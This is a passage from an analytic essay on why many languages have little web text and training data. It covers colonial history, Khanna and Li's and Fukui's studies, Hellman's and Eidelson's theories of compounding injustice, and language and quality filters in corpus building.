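These differences are large, but far too small to explain the differences in text. Many developers take their web text from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists Gujarati at 0.0127 per cent of pages in a 2026 crawl and Amharic, the main language of government in Ethiopia, at 0.0046 per cent. A program generated that report and its audit of sources was incomplete, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Gujarati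 has about 65 million native speakers, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population, so its share of pages is about one-sixtieth of its share of people. For Amharic the figure is about one-ninetieth.

About half of the world's websites are in English, but fewer than one person in five speaks it, including second-language speakers. Kazemi and colleagues cite a 2024 count in which only 38 of the world's 7,000 or more languages each accounted for over 0.1 per cent of web content.

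Modest inequalities can multiply into a large gap between the amounts of web text in two languages. The amount in each language is roughly N × a × w × s, where N is the number of speakers, a is the share of them online, w is how much each online speaker publishes on the open web, and s is the share of that text written in the language. Suppose two languages have 50 million speakers each, but 93 per cent of the first group are online, as in rich countries, and only 32 per cent of the second, as in poor ones. Suppose also that online speakers of the first language publish twice as much and write 95 per cent of it in their own language, while those of the second write only 10 per cent in theirs. The first language then has (0.93 / 0.32) × 2 × (0.95 / 0.10), or about 55, times as much web text, and unequal access accounts for a factor of only about three.

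Colonial schooling would mainly affect s, the choice of language. It has the largest effect here only because of the example's assumptions. Measuring it would require finding out what bilingual people write in each of their languages.

Common Crawl's archive has also missed some text that exists online. The organization acknowledges that English is overrepresented in its collection, and in December 2024 it began asking speakers of other languages to send in web addresses.

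Wikipedia is another standard part of a training corpus, and English has a much smaller share of its articles (around 7 million of some 65 million) than of websites. The second-largest edition by number of articles is in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, because a Swedish linguist's program wrote nearly all of its roughly 6 million entries. Article counts are therefore a poor measure of how much people write in each language.

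### A census of missing languages

Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, tried to measure the gap between offline strength and online presence for all 7,613 living languages in Ethnologue, a standard catalogue. They scored each language's *vitality* from its number of first-language speakers and a scale of how securely people use it and pass it on to their children. A second score, *digitality*, measures its presence online by combining counts from Common Crawl, Wikipedia, an archive of language materials and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Subtracting vitality from digitality shows whether a language is more or less visible online than its strength offline would suggest.

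They then sorted the languages into four groups:

| Group | Vitality | Digitality | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongholds | high | high | 33% |
| Digital Echoes | low | high | 6% |
| Fading Voices | low | low | 36% |
| Invisible Giants | high | low | 27% |

Digital Echoes are often languages with an old literature or religious use, whose texts remain online while their everyday speakers dwindle. Khanna and Li are most concerned about the Invisible Giants, which they describe as about 2,000 languages "with millions of speakers" and almost no digital presence. They open by comparing Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers and very little material online, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a great deal of material online.

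The contrast between Javanese and Icelandic is real, but the claim about 2,000 languages can't be right. Ethnologue has counted only about 400 languages with a million or more first-language speakers, and many of those, such as English and Hindi, are Strongholds. Even if all 400 were Invisible Giants, four-fifths of the 2,000 languages in that group would have fewer than a million speakers. Khanna and Li also describe the 2,000 languages as "collectively spoken by millions", which is true but much less striking, since 2,000 languages with 5,000 speakers each would have 10 million between them.

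Khanna and Li say they divided the languages at the median of each score, but the two groups with high vitality add up to 60 per cent, and no more than half of a set can lie above its median. Perhaps they divided the scores at zero, which would be the average if the scores were standardised. A language's group would then depend on how lopsided the distribution of scores is, as well as on the language's vitality.

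Khanna and Li's software also can't recognise most of the languages in their study. They identified the language of web pages with two programs, fastText and CLD3, whose standard versions cover 176 and about 107 languages respectively. For thousands of other languages, a count of zero in Common Crawl may mean only that the software had no label for them. Khanna and Li acknowledge that the study also leaves out private messages, though developers presumably can't train on most of those.

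Invisible Giants are concentrated in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Indigenous regions of the Americas, while even small European languages do well. Khanna and Li conclude that this pattern reproduces colonial domination, but neither of their scores measures colonial rule. A map of present poverty, or of countries with very many languages, would look much the same. Papua New Guinea has more than 800 languages, and no government could easily run schools and newspapers in all of them, whoever had ruled the country. To isolate the effect of colonial rule, researchers would have to compare languages whose speakers are similar in number, income and internet access but have different colonial histories.

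Javanese text is scarce partly because of Dutch colonial policy and partly because of a decision by Indonesian nationalists. The Dutch taught their own language to a small elite and, for convenience, ran much of the colony in Malay. In 1928 the nationalists adopted Malay as the national language and called it Indonesian, partly because it wasn't the language of the largest group, the Javanese. Javanese speakers now learn Indonesian at school and do much of their writing in it, and about 1 per cent of Common Crawl's pages are in Indonesian.

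### Empires and writing systems

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) includes imperial history as a variable, which Khanna and Li did not. Fukui's database covers 300 writing systems, ancient and modern, but only 45 had comparable texts, mostly translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Bible. Fukui counted how many tokens four tokenizers used per written character in those 45. The median script needed 8.6 times as many tokens per character as English, and Limbu, a script of the eastern Himalaya, needed 31.7 times as many.

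Fukui then tested a chain in which imperial intervention reduces the number of speakers, fewer speakers write less web text, and less text leads to less efficient tokenization. The estimated effects of the three steps were −0.68, 1.08 and −0.40. Multiplying them gives an indirect effect of about 0.29, meaning that more intervention goes with more tokens per character. After controlling for speakers and text, the direct effect of intervention was −0.22, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Fukui interprets this as inequality without intention, because population loss and scarce text were enough to produce it without any engineer favouring imperial scripts.

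This argument is more careful than inferring a cause from a map, but it is still weak evidence. Failing to find a direct effect in 45 scripts doesn't rule one out. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.5 either way, so there could be a sizeable direct effect in either direction. The indirect effect is also uncertain. One standard method gives a 95 per cent interval from 0.006 to 0.756, while the more conservative method that Fukui prefers gives −0.044 to 0.667, which includes zero. Fukui calls the result suggestive, not confirmatory.

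Fukui also controlled for national income, but only in the last step, from text to tokens. That step hardly needed the check, because developers build tokenizers by giving short codes to sequences that are frequent in their data. The historical claim depends on the first step, where the direction of cause is unclear. Empires may have found small peoples easier to conquer, so a small population could be partly a cause of the intervention as well as a result of it. Some of the speaker numbers also came from a language model's built-in knowledge, which is a poor source for the variable on which the whole chain depends.

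Using scripts as the unit also causes problems. English, Yoruba and Swahili all use the Latin alphabet, so the study can't detect what happened when English displaced African languages in schools. Two brothers in Guinea invented Adlam, Fukui's main example, for the Fulani language in the 1980s. Guinea had become independent in 1958, so no empire can have reduced the number of Adlam's users. Fukui says that 40 million people use the script, but that is closer to the number of Fulani speakers, most of whom don't write in Adlam.

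Fukui's conclusion that a question in Limbu costs 31.7 times as much as the same question in English also exaggerates what users pay. One Limbu character often represents a whole syllable, so a translation into Limbu should need fewer characters than the English text. If it needed half as many, the question would cost about 16 times as much as in English, close to the maximum that Petrov and colleagues found when they compared whole translations.

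The study's simpler comparisons are mixed. All four tokenizers broke 54.2 per cent of scripts with a history of outside intervention into raw bytes, the least efficient treatment, compared with 33.8 per cent of scripts that developed without it. Yet the simple correlation between the intensity of intervention and a script's overall digital support was close to zero.

Fukui's best evidence that the training corpus matters comes from a separate test, in which four models from American and Chinese companies answered ten yes-or-no questions about each of the 300 scripts. The models tended to get the same kinds of question wrong. Since different teams built them, shared training text is a likely reason. Ambiguous questions are another, because 75 of the 172 items that all four models got wrong asked whether a script is used for religion, and Fukui concedes that experts could disagree about some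 of the answers. In either case, the test can't show that empires shaped the training text.

### Countries that test the colonial account

Iceland and Ireland were both under foreign rule into the twentieth century, and both are now rich and well connected. Icelanders had a printed Bible in their own language from 1584 and went on teaching and worshipping in it under Danish rule. Today 98.2 per cent of them are online, according to World Report Now's *Internet users by country*, which republishes World Bank data. They write mostly in Icelandic. In Ireland, the national schools that Britain set up from 1831 taught in English, and the famine of the 1840s hit Irish-speaking areas hardest. In the 2022 census, about 72,000 people said they spoke Irish daily outside education.

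The language used in schools probably explains at least part of why these two languages fared so differently; present wealth and internet access can't explain it. A comparison of two countries is limited evidence, but it supports the colonial account.

Ethiopia is evidence against the claim that colonial languages are the main cause of missing text. Italy occupied the country only from 1936 to 1941, and Ethiopian governments have long used Amharic in offices, courts and schools. Yet Amharic's share of pages is even further below its share of speakers than Gujarati's. Poverty and low internet use are the most likely reasons.

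Colonial rule does not always leave a country's own language scarce online. France ruled Vietnam for decades, and Japan removed Korean from the schools it controlled before 1945. After independence, both countries returned to their own languages in schools and government. Vietnamese now accounts for about 1 per cent of Common Crawl's pages, in line with its number of speakers, and Korean has a slightly smaller share.

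Japanese has about 5 per cent of the pages, while Japan has only 1.5 per cent of the world's people. Mass schooling in Japanese and early prosperity explain the figure better than conquest does. Japan was a colonial power, but the text comes from Japan, with hardly any from the former colonies where it had imposed its language.

Chinese and Japanese have similar shares of Common Crawl, although around a sixth of humanity speaks Chinese as a first language. People in China write enormous amounts, but the archive misses much of it because outside crawlers can't enter apps such as WeChat. Fukui classes Chinese characters among the scripts of imperial administration, which is historically fair, but the colonial account would then predict that Chinese is overrepresented in Common Crawl, when it is actually underrepresented.

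A narrower account fits all these countries better. How much text a language has depends largely on whether schools and offices use it now, whether its speakers can afford to write online, and whether crawlers can reach what they write. Colonial rule had a lasting influence on which languages schools and offices use in Ireland and much of Africa, but much less in Vietnam and Korea.

### How a ranking can grow without a planner

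In *Words of the World* (2001), the Dutch sociologist Abram de Swaan explained why people keep writing in a colonial language once nobody forces them to. He described the world's languages as a system connected by people who speak more than one. Thousands of peripheral languages connect through about a hundred central ones, which connect through a dozen or so supercentral languages such as Arabic, French and Swahili. English connects the supercentral languages.

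De Swaan measured a language's usefulness for communication by its *Q-value*, Q = p × c, where p is the share of all people in the system who speak the language and c is the share of multilingual people who speak it. The second share matters because multilingual people can relay messages to people who don't speak the language.

In a hypothetical country of 100 people, 40 are native speakers of local language A, 30 of B and 30 of C. Ten people from each group have also learned E, the language of a former colonial power, and nobody knows any other second language. A's Q-value is 0.40 × 10/30, or about 0.13, and those of B and C are 0.10. E is nobody's first language and has only 30 speakers, but every multilingual person knows it, so its Q-value is 0.30 × 1 = 0.30, the highest of the four.

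Suppose that someone who speaks only A wants to learn a second language. De Swaan applied the same formula to all the languages a person speaks, taken together. With A and B, this person could talk to 70 people, including 20 of the 30 multilinguals, which gives 0.70 × 20/30, or about 0.47. With A and E, they could talk to only 60 people, but these would include all the multilinguals, so the value is 0.60. Learning E is the better choice on this measure, and speakers of B and C would reach the same conclusion. Each person who learns E then makes it more useful to the next. These sensible individual choices produce a ranking of languages by usefulness that nobody planned.

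The formula doesn't explain why 30 people already know E. If the first schools had instead taught A to ten speakers of B and ten speakers of C, 60 people would speak A, including every multilingual person. A's Q-value would be 0.60, and there would be no reason to learn E for use inside the country. So the model is much better at explaining why a language stays dominant than how it became dominant.

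Robert Phillipson, a linguist who once worked for the British Council, Britain's cultural agency, argued in *Linguistic Imperialism* (1992) that English spread partly because British and American institutions promoted it. He drew evidence from their own records. In the 1950s a committee under the Earl of Drogheda advised the British government to expand English teaching overseas to aid trade and political influence. In 1961 specialists from across the Commonwealth met at Makerere in Uganda to discuss how to teach English. Phillipson read their report as favouring an early start, lessons entirely in English and, ideally, native speakers as teachers. He argued that these principles had little basis in research and kept newly independent countries dependent on British staff and textbooks.

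Documents of this kind show what officials wanted, but not how much those officials did to spread English. In *World English* (2002), Janina Brutt-Griffler used colonial records to argue that British administrators often restricted English to a small elite, because they wanted manual workers and feared educated people without jobs, while many Africans and Asians demanded more of it. This weakens the claim that Britain simply imposed its language on everyone. The history is no less unequal, though, because a language that only a few may learn is an especially clear mark of rank.

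De Swaan and Phillipson disagree less than it seems, since a policy can start a process that later continues without it. If Phillipson is right, some officials tried to place English above other languages, but decades before anyone trained a chatbot, so their intent would not count under the narrower form of the intent criterion.

### Does more text make a model more faithful?

A shortage of text matters for cultural skew only if it changes models' answers. Kazemi and colleagues provide the most direct test, but it is dated because OpenAI has since replaced the models it covers, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, several times. They asked each model, in the local language, to answer survey questions as a citizen of a given country would. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the least web content as for those with the most. Even so, web content predicted accuracy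 less well for GPT-4o than for GPT-4-turbo.

The correlation between the amount of text in a language and fidelity can weaken because results improve in languages with little text or because they get worse in languages with plenty. The first would be encouraging, since it would suggest that developers can make fidelity depend less on the amount of text. But at least some of the second happened too, as GPT-4o did worse than its predecessor in some languages with plenty of text, most noticeably in English for the United States.

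The study's method of counting errors may also inflate the connection, because the margin for error is half the national average and so is smaller where averages are low. On a scale from 1 to 10, an answer of 3 counts as an error where the average is 2, but an answer of 5 does not where the average is 8, although it is three times as far off. Many poorer and more religious countries have low averages on questions such as whether abortion can be justified, and their languages often have little text. These countries would then have more errors even if the model missed every country's average by the same distance. Measuring the distance itself would avoid this.

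Kazemi and colleagues also dropped Mandarin after finding an unusually high error rate. They had some reason to, since the Chinese version of the survey lacked 18 of the questions. But Mandarin has far more text than most of the languages they kept, so including it would probably have weakened the correlation.

Their test measures how well a model can imitate a country on request, so it doesn't explain which values the model expresses when nobody mentions a country. Finnish makes up well under 1 per cent of the web, but Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's default answers were closest to Finland's. If the default answers simply followed the amount of text in each national language, they should have been closest to those of a large English-speaking country.

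## Whether an unjust past makes a present imbalance a hierarchy

Colonial rule explains part of the shortage of text in some languages and very little of it in others. Whether that explanation matters is a separate question, since developers train a model on texts without access to the reasons people wrote them.

### Two identical corpora

Imagine two worlds. In one, a colonial government closed community B's schools and punished children for speaking B's language, and B's members still write mostly in the language of community A. In the other, B's members took up A's language because they liked it, without any pressure. By coincidence, both histories leave the same texts on the web. A developer in each world downloads them and runs the same training program with the same random numbers, so the two models have identical weights and respond identically to any prompt.

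The two models behave alike, as Thomsen's two hiring programs do, so if people also use them in the same way, either both encode a hierarchy or neither does. Someone who says that only the colonial model does is using "encoded hierarchy" the way we use "stolen", to describe a thing's history. A stolen bicycle can be identical to one its rider bought. It is still stolen, but nobody can confirm this by examining the frame, and knowing it doesn't help us predict how the bicycle rides.

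Whether a food is poisonous depends on who eats it. Chocolate, for example, is poisonous to dogs but not to people. Under the structural criterion, whether a cultural skew counts as a hierarchy similarly depends largely on the society around the model, including whether that society has an unjust history.

The coincidence is far-fetched. Colonial rule leaves behind handbooks, court records and memoirs, and in the world of free choice a memoir like Ngũgĩ's would have to be fiction. Real corpora with such different pasts would differ in content, and the models trained on them would probably differ too. But researchers could find those differences by testing the models, without knowing any history. The thought experiment removes them to isolate whether the past matters by itself.

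### Carrying an old injustice forward

Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has developed the fullest argument that an unjust past makes a present imbalance a hierarchy. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman 2017) starts from *Local 189, United Papermakers v. United States*, a 1969 federal appeals court decision. A paper mill in Louisiana had reserved its better-paid jobs for white workers. After it gave up formal segregation, it still based promotions on time in particular jobs rather than time at the mill. A Black worker with twenty years at the mill could lose a promotion to a white worker with two, because the company had never let him work in the jobs that counted towards promotion.

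The seniority rule was the same for everyone, and the records were correct. The court nevertheless held that an employer who carries past discrimination forward in this way is still discriminating, except where safety or efficiency requires the system. (The Supreme Court later took a narrower view. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977) it read the Civil Rights Act as protecting genuine seniority systems even if they perpetuate discrimination from before the Act.)

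In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) turns the court's idea into a general moral principle. Someone *compounds* an injustice if they make its harm worse or more lasting by taking the injustice or its direct effects as a reason for acting. Her clearest example is Amy, whose partner has abused her. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that wants accurate prices will charge Amy more, which adds to the harm the abuse has already done her.

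Aliyah's case is less direct. She went to a bad school because the state distributed money unjustly, and an employer turns her down for lack of skills. Even though the employer may know nothing about her school, Hellman thinks the employer compounds the injustice, because it chose its criteria in a society where it could expect some applicants to lack skills for this reason.

The principle gives a reason against an action, but other reasons can outweigh it. Hellman accepts that an employer may need the skills Aliyah lacks, and that the principle might change the outcome only in close cases. An insurer that disregarded applicants' history of abuse when its rivals didn't might lose customers, so she thinks a law may be necessary. Most American states already restrict insurers in this way.

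### Wrong data and accurate records of injustice

Hellman describes two ways injustice can get into data. If sexist managers give women worse reviews than their work deserves, the data are wrong, and more accurate data would help. In Aliyah's case the data are correct, because she lacks the skills, and a more accurate test would only confirm it. Hellman thinks researchers have concentrated too much on inaccurate data and neglected data that correctly record the results of injustice.

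A training corpus contains both false claims and accurate records of an imbalance. A colonial handbook that calls Gikuyu farmers lazy is wrong about the farmers. The small number of web pages in Gikuyu may accurately reflect how little people have published in the language. A developer can remove the handbook or outweigh it with better sources, but fact-checking will not add any Gikuyu text to the corpus.

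It is also unclear what an accurate corpus would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that people who ask for representative data may want groups to appear in proportion to their numbers, or enough examples of each group for the system to work equally well for all. Gujarati speakers are under 1 per cent of the world's people, so a proportional corpus might contain too little Gujarati for the system to answer as well as it does in English.

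### Does training use injustice as a reason?

Hellman's examples are decisions about particular people, such as a price or a job offer, but a developer who downloads the web makes no decision about any Yoruba speaker. The developer uses the text because it is plentiful and cheap, and would have the same reasons if the shortage of Yoruba text had an innocent cause.

Making things worse for a victim of injustice does not by itself compound the injustice. Eidelson's *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021) recounts Hellman's example of a business that opens near a competitor struggling after a recent robbery. The new business adds to the competitor's losses, but its owner compounds the injustice only if the robbery or the resulting difficulties were a reason for opening. A developer that uses web data as it finds it seems more like an owner who would have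 opened there anyway.

Other decisions fit the definition better. Suppose a company leaves Yoruba off its list of supported languages because there is too little Yoruba text to meet its quality standard. The shortage is the company's reason for serving Yoruba speakers worse, just as Aliyah's lack of skills is the employer's reason for rejecting her. If colonial schooling caused the shortage, the company compounds an injustice, even if everyone there wishes Yoruba speakers well.

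Hellman requires the company to have only good evidence about the cause, not certainty, and the reason is weaker if the evidence is weaker. The company would therefore have a strong reason to make an effort for Irish and a much weaker one for Amharic, since Italy occupied Ethiopia for only five years. This is uncomfortable because Amharic speakers are on average far poorer and have less chance of using a good model in another language. Hellman limits her argument to injustice because she is more confident about it, but she doesn't deny that people may also have a reason not to compound misfortune, and that reason might apply to Amharic.

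Another problem is that Amy and Aliyah suffered the original injustice themselves, whereas most people whom colonial teachers punished for speaking their own language are now old or dead. A student in Lagos today inherits the consequences. If she has to study in a language she barely understands, she may well be suffering an injustice, but it is happening now, and colonial rule only partly explains it. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) that what justice requires depends on present circumstances, so claims based on an old wrong can lapse as circumstances change. If he is right, the student's situation today matters more than how her language lost its place in the schools.

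### Harm from the pattern itself

Benjamin Eidelson, a law professor at Harvard, agrees with Hellman that accurate decisions can be wrong, but he thinks they are wrong because of their future effects. Inequality is *patterned* if members of a socially important group, such as a race or gender, are disproportionately among the worse off. Eidelson argues that patterned inequality does damage that an equally large inequality spread at random would not.

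Self-confirming stereotypes are one cause of this damage. Suppose a good job is worth 10,000 dollars more to an applicant than the alternative, and training for it costs 3,000. Employers have only a short interview to judge who has trained, and they are less willing to believe that applicants from B have. For someone from A, training raises the chance of getting the job from 10 to 60 per cent, which is worth 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 dollars. For someone from B, it raises the chance from 5 to 25 per cent, which is worth only 2,000. Since training is worth more than it costs only for A's members, they train and B's members don't. Employers then find fewer trained applicants from B and take this as evidence that their distrust was justified. The outcome would be the same whether that distrust began under colonial rule or with a statistical error.

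Segregation makes the harm worse, because people who mostly know other members of a poor group have fewer contacts who can help them. Stigma also makes it worse, because it leads others to see the group's troubles as normal or deserved. Eidelson contrasts the American responses to crack cocaine in Black communities and to opioids in white ones.

He argues that choosing the best candidates tends to preserve such a pattern, even if the employer knows exactly who would do the job best, because people with worse opportunities have had less chance to develop their skills. Real predictions are imperfect, which makes the pattern worse. A future top performer from a disadvantaged group tends to have less in common with other top performers, so a program trained on past successes is more likely to miss her. A quality filter could similarly miss an excellent essay by a member of B because it doesn't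 resemble excellent essays by members of A.

Eidelson says that the case for breaking up such a pattern would be just as strong if the same facts "had somehow come about innocently". That case still depends on whether the remedy works. If a bank relaxed its lending rules and many of the new borrowers lost their homes, his argument could favour the old rules. Likewise, a developer who pads a corpus with bad machine translations might produce a model that writes fluent Yoruba but gets the facts wrong. Yoruba speakers could then be worse off than with a model whose answers are poor enough that they distrust it.

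His examples are hiring, lending and parole, where somebody distributes opportunities or freedom. As with the legal tests, applying his argument to a cultural skew requires evidence that the skew affects people's schoolwork, their jobs or how others regard them.

### The dispute over compounding

Eidelson doubts that compounding an injustice is a separate wrong. Amy is already badly off through no fault of her own, and many people think we should avoid making such people worse off. That view would explain much of our discomfort about her insurance, but it would apply equally to a woman whose life expectancy had fallen through illness.

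He thinks the rest of the discomfort comes from what the insurer's behaviour seems to express. An insurer that treats abuse as just another factor in its calculations may appear to accept it. To show that this discomfort doesn't depend on compounding, he imagines an employer who rejects a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa because of a generalisation about Black applicants. The immigrant has suffered little racial injustice that the rejection could compound, yet the decision seems objectionable in the same way.

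Eidelson argues that if the objection is really about expression, it disappears when the decision-maker would use the same criterion in a just world. He imagines a state that gives prisoners a personality test before releasing them early. One prisoner fails because childhood abuse made him more violent. The state would want to know about his violence even if nobody had ever abused a child, so Eidelson sees no sense in which the state makes the abuse its own. The same could be said of a company that declines to support any language with too little text, whatever the cause of the shortage.

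Hellman replied in *Personal Responsibility in an Unjust World* (2021). She accepts that patterned inequality is harmful and that people have reason not to entrench it, but denies that this fully explains the unease about algorithmic prediction. She still thinks compounding an injustice is wrong whatever the action expresses, and suggests the disagreement may result from differing intuitions.

One can test those intuitions by comparing Aliyah with someone who is equally unskilled because lightning destroyed his school. The state seems to owe Aliyah something it doesn't owe him, because it caused her disadvantage. It's much less clear that an employer with no connection to either school should favour her. This makes Hellman's principle more persuasive for institutions that had some part in the original injustice, such as a government that ran the schools, than for a company founded decades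 later.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a political theorist at Aarhus University, also rejects the principle. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* (2022), he argues that it owes some of its appeal to a different duty, which he calls the proportionality duty. *Discrimination, Fairness, and the Use of Algorithms* (Holm and Lippert-Rasmussen 2023) summarises his view that acts compounding injustice are often wrong, but only because they are disrespectful or disproportionately disadvantage a group that is already unjustly disadvantaged. He also finds that algorithms rarely violate some versions of the principle.

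His view gives the past a smaller role than Hellman's does. A developer can breach the proportionality duty without using an injustice as a reason for its actions. But the group must already be *unjustly* disadvantaged, and we may have to look at history to find out whether it is.

### When past and present come apart

Varying the past and the present separately shows the disagreement most clearly. Suppose that in each case the developer leaves out B's language because too little text is available in it.

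| Why B has little text | B's position today | Reason to object for Hellman | Reason to object for Eidelson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial rule | Poor and looked down on | Yes | Yes |
| Free choice | Poor and looked down on | Not from the shortage, unless misfortune also counts | Yes |
| Colonial rule | Equal to A | Yes, if living people still suffer the effects | Little or none |
| Free choice | Equal to A | No | No |

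Irish comes close to the third row. British rule did much to make the language scarce, but its speakers today are not a poor or despised group. A developer that neglects Irish may be continuing an old wrong, and Irish speakers may reasonably resent that. But it would be odd to say that the model places them in a low social rank if they neither hold one already nor get one from the model.

The second row is a harder case for anyone who thinks a hierarchy needs an unjust origin. The grandparents of B's speakers voluntarily gave up writing, but that does little to help the speakers if employers despise them and models serve them badly. Anderson's definition of hierarchy as durable, group-based inequality applies to them, and it includes no condition on how the inequality began.

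Eidelson's account is therefore better for judging whether a hierarchy exists, and Hellman's is more useful for deciding what someone owes to its victims. A person can compound an injustice without any hierarchy of groups, as when an insurer overcharges the victim of an isolated crime. History still matters as evidence, because people may still associate a once-banned language with servants and failure at school, and researchers who know about the ban will know to test for this. But if the association has disappeared, the past ban alone doesn't sustain the hierarchy.

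### The defence that a model only reflects the world

A corpus taken from the web can reflect only the part of the web that crawlers reach. So the common reply to complaints about a skewed model, that it just mirrors the world, is not strictly true.

Pretraining pushes a model to mirror its corpus. Suppose that 80 per cent of the texts on a question give answer X and 20 per cent give answer Y. If the model gives X a probability of p, its average loss is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = 0.8. Ideal training would therefore reproduce the split exactly.

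A model that has learned that split perfectly from the corpus can still exaggerate the majority view in its answers. Developers often set a *temperature*, T, below 1 to make answers more predictable. The program then raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5, X's share rises from 80 per cent to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94 per cent. If the program always picks the most likely answer, Y never appears.

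Even if a model reflects existing inequality exactly, its accuracy is no defence for Hellman, because accurate data can carry an injustice forward. For Eidelson, copying an unequal pattern faithfully is an effective way to sustain it. Lippert-Rasmussen would ask whether using the model shows disrespect or puts a disproportionate burden on people who are already unjustly disadvantaged. None of them would treat accuracy as a sufficient defence, though they could all accept a particular use of the model if the alternatives were worse.

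The same issue arises when researchers choose how to measure fairness. Suppose an employer has rated 1,000 applicants from A and 1,000 from B, and found 400 from A and 200 from B suitable, because B's schools are worse. A program that reproduces these ratings makes no errors for either group, so it passes any test that compares error rates. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), call such tests *bias-preserving*, because a program that matches its data perfectly always passes them.

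A program does not automatically pass a *bias-transforming* measure. The simplest such measure requires equal selection rates, and this program fails it because it selects 40 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B. Someone then has to decide whether the gap is justified. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that bias-preserving measures fit poorly with European discrimination law, which aims to reduce existing inequality as well as prevent new discrimination.

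Checking how well a language model predicts unseen web pages is bias-preserving in their sense, because a perfect copy of the web would pass. Comparing the accuracy of medical answers in English and Yoruba is not, even though it compares error rates. The right dose of a drug doesn't depend on how many pages mention it, so a model could copy the web perfectly and still fail. Questions of value have no such independent standard. A developer who doesn't want to reproduce the web's mixture of opinions has to choose another mixture and defend it.

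People sometimes need an AI system to reflect past injustice accurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that algorithms can make the effects of past injustice more visible and so prompt people to reconsider the law. A historian studying how settlers' newspapers wrote about Gikuyu farmers needs a model that accurately reproduces the newspapers' contempt. But a student in Nairobi who asks an assistant about Gikuyu farming needs to learn about the farming, and repeating the settlers' opinions doesn't help her, even if they faithfully reflect the corpus.

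## Which parts of the skew developers choose

Even a developer who only wants to copy the web has to decide which pages to keep. Developers also decide how often each language appears in the training data, how to split text into tokens, who judges the model's answers and which values to write down. These choices contribute to the skew, even though often nobody chose the skew itself. Several of them have known alternatives with measured effects.

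### Sorting pages by language

To collect Welsh text, a developer runs a program that guesses the language of each page and gives each guess a confidence score, then discards pages that score below some threshold. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) reports that in mC4, a Google corpus of web text in about 100 languages, only 40 per cent of the documents labelled as Marathi were well-formed Marathi, and half were in other languages. When the researchers raised the threshold from 0.7 to 0.95, they removed 6.1 per cent of all documents in the corpus, but 86 per cent of those labelled as Welsh and 85 per cent of those labelled as Sindhi.

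Much of the discarded "Welsh" was probably something else, since a check of several hundred documents in various languages found clearly fewer mistakes after the filtering. A model may also learn better Welsh from a small, clean collection than from a large, dirty one. But if a detector gives lower confidence scores to Welsh than to English, a single threshold also discards more genuine Welsh. FineWeb2, a 2025 corpus of more than 1,000 languages, uses a separate threshold for each language.

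Language filters can also misjudge varieties of one language. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Caricatures* that these filters scored texts in African American Language lower than texts in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak.

### What counts as good writing

The crudest filter is a blocklist. Google's C4 corpus left out every page that contained a word from a list of mostly obscene terms. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues found that this removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 6.2 per cent of those in white-aligned English. The newer counts by Deas and colleagues imply that it removed about 37 per cent of the documents that a classifier labelled African American and under 8 per cent of all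 documents.

Quality filters came next. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a program to distinguish reference texts, such as Wikipedia and books, from ordinary web pages, and favoured pages that resembled the reference texts. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas, and its scores did not correlate with factual accuracy or literary acclaim. This example is close to the filter test case.

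Developers now often use a language model to select training text. A large model scores a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and developers train a smaller program to predict those scores, then use it to score the whole corpus. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) tested a method of this kind in 35 languages and found that it selected better training text than hand-written rules did.

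Developers choose which model scores their training text. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) and *Fanar* (2025) describe two projects to build Arabic models, and both projects took their scores from Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Fanar's smaller scoring program was right about 70 per cent of the time, and the project's developers dropped pages that scored 0 or 1. Alibaba's model therefore helped to determine what Arabic text these models learned from. The developers had reason to want a new filter, since *Fanar* shows a high-quality Arabic article that failed one of the filters designed for C4, an English corpus.

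A page may get a high educational score partly because it sounds like an encyclopedia. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its score enough to get it past the filter. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that one filter's bias toward short texts disappeared when researchers matched the lengths of the good and bad examples used to train it. A developer could try the same remedy for style by including good examples from more than one tradition of writing.

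Educational filters can greatly change a community's share of a corpus. According to Deas and colleagues, the share of documents in African American Language falls roughly thirtyfold, from about 0.03 per cent in the FineWeb corpus to 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that such a filter kept.

They also tested 16 filters on web pages and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream white English. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as an example of good writing, so favouring text that resembles Wikipedia doesn't always produce the expected bias against African American English. However, the comparison used pages that a classifier rated at least 80 per cent likely to be African American English. When native speakers checked pages with such scores in C4, they found recognisable features of the variety in fewer than a third. Many of the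 misclassified pages were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which a filter ought to discard. The count of 13 is therefore weaker evidence about how filters treat people's actual writing than it first appears.

Filtering also benefits speakers of the language whose text it removes. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a small German model whose developers trained one version on text their pipeline had rejected. That version did worst on German tests. The case for filtering is strong, but it doesn't justify every filter.

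### How often the model sees each language

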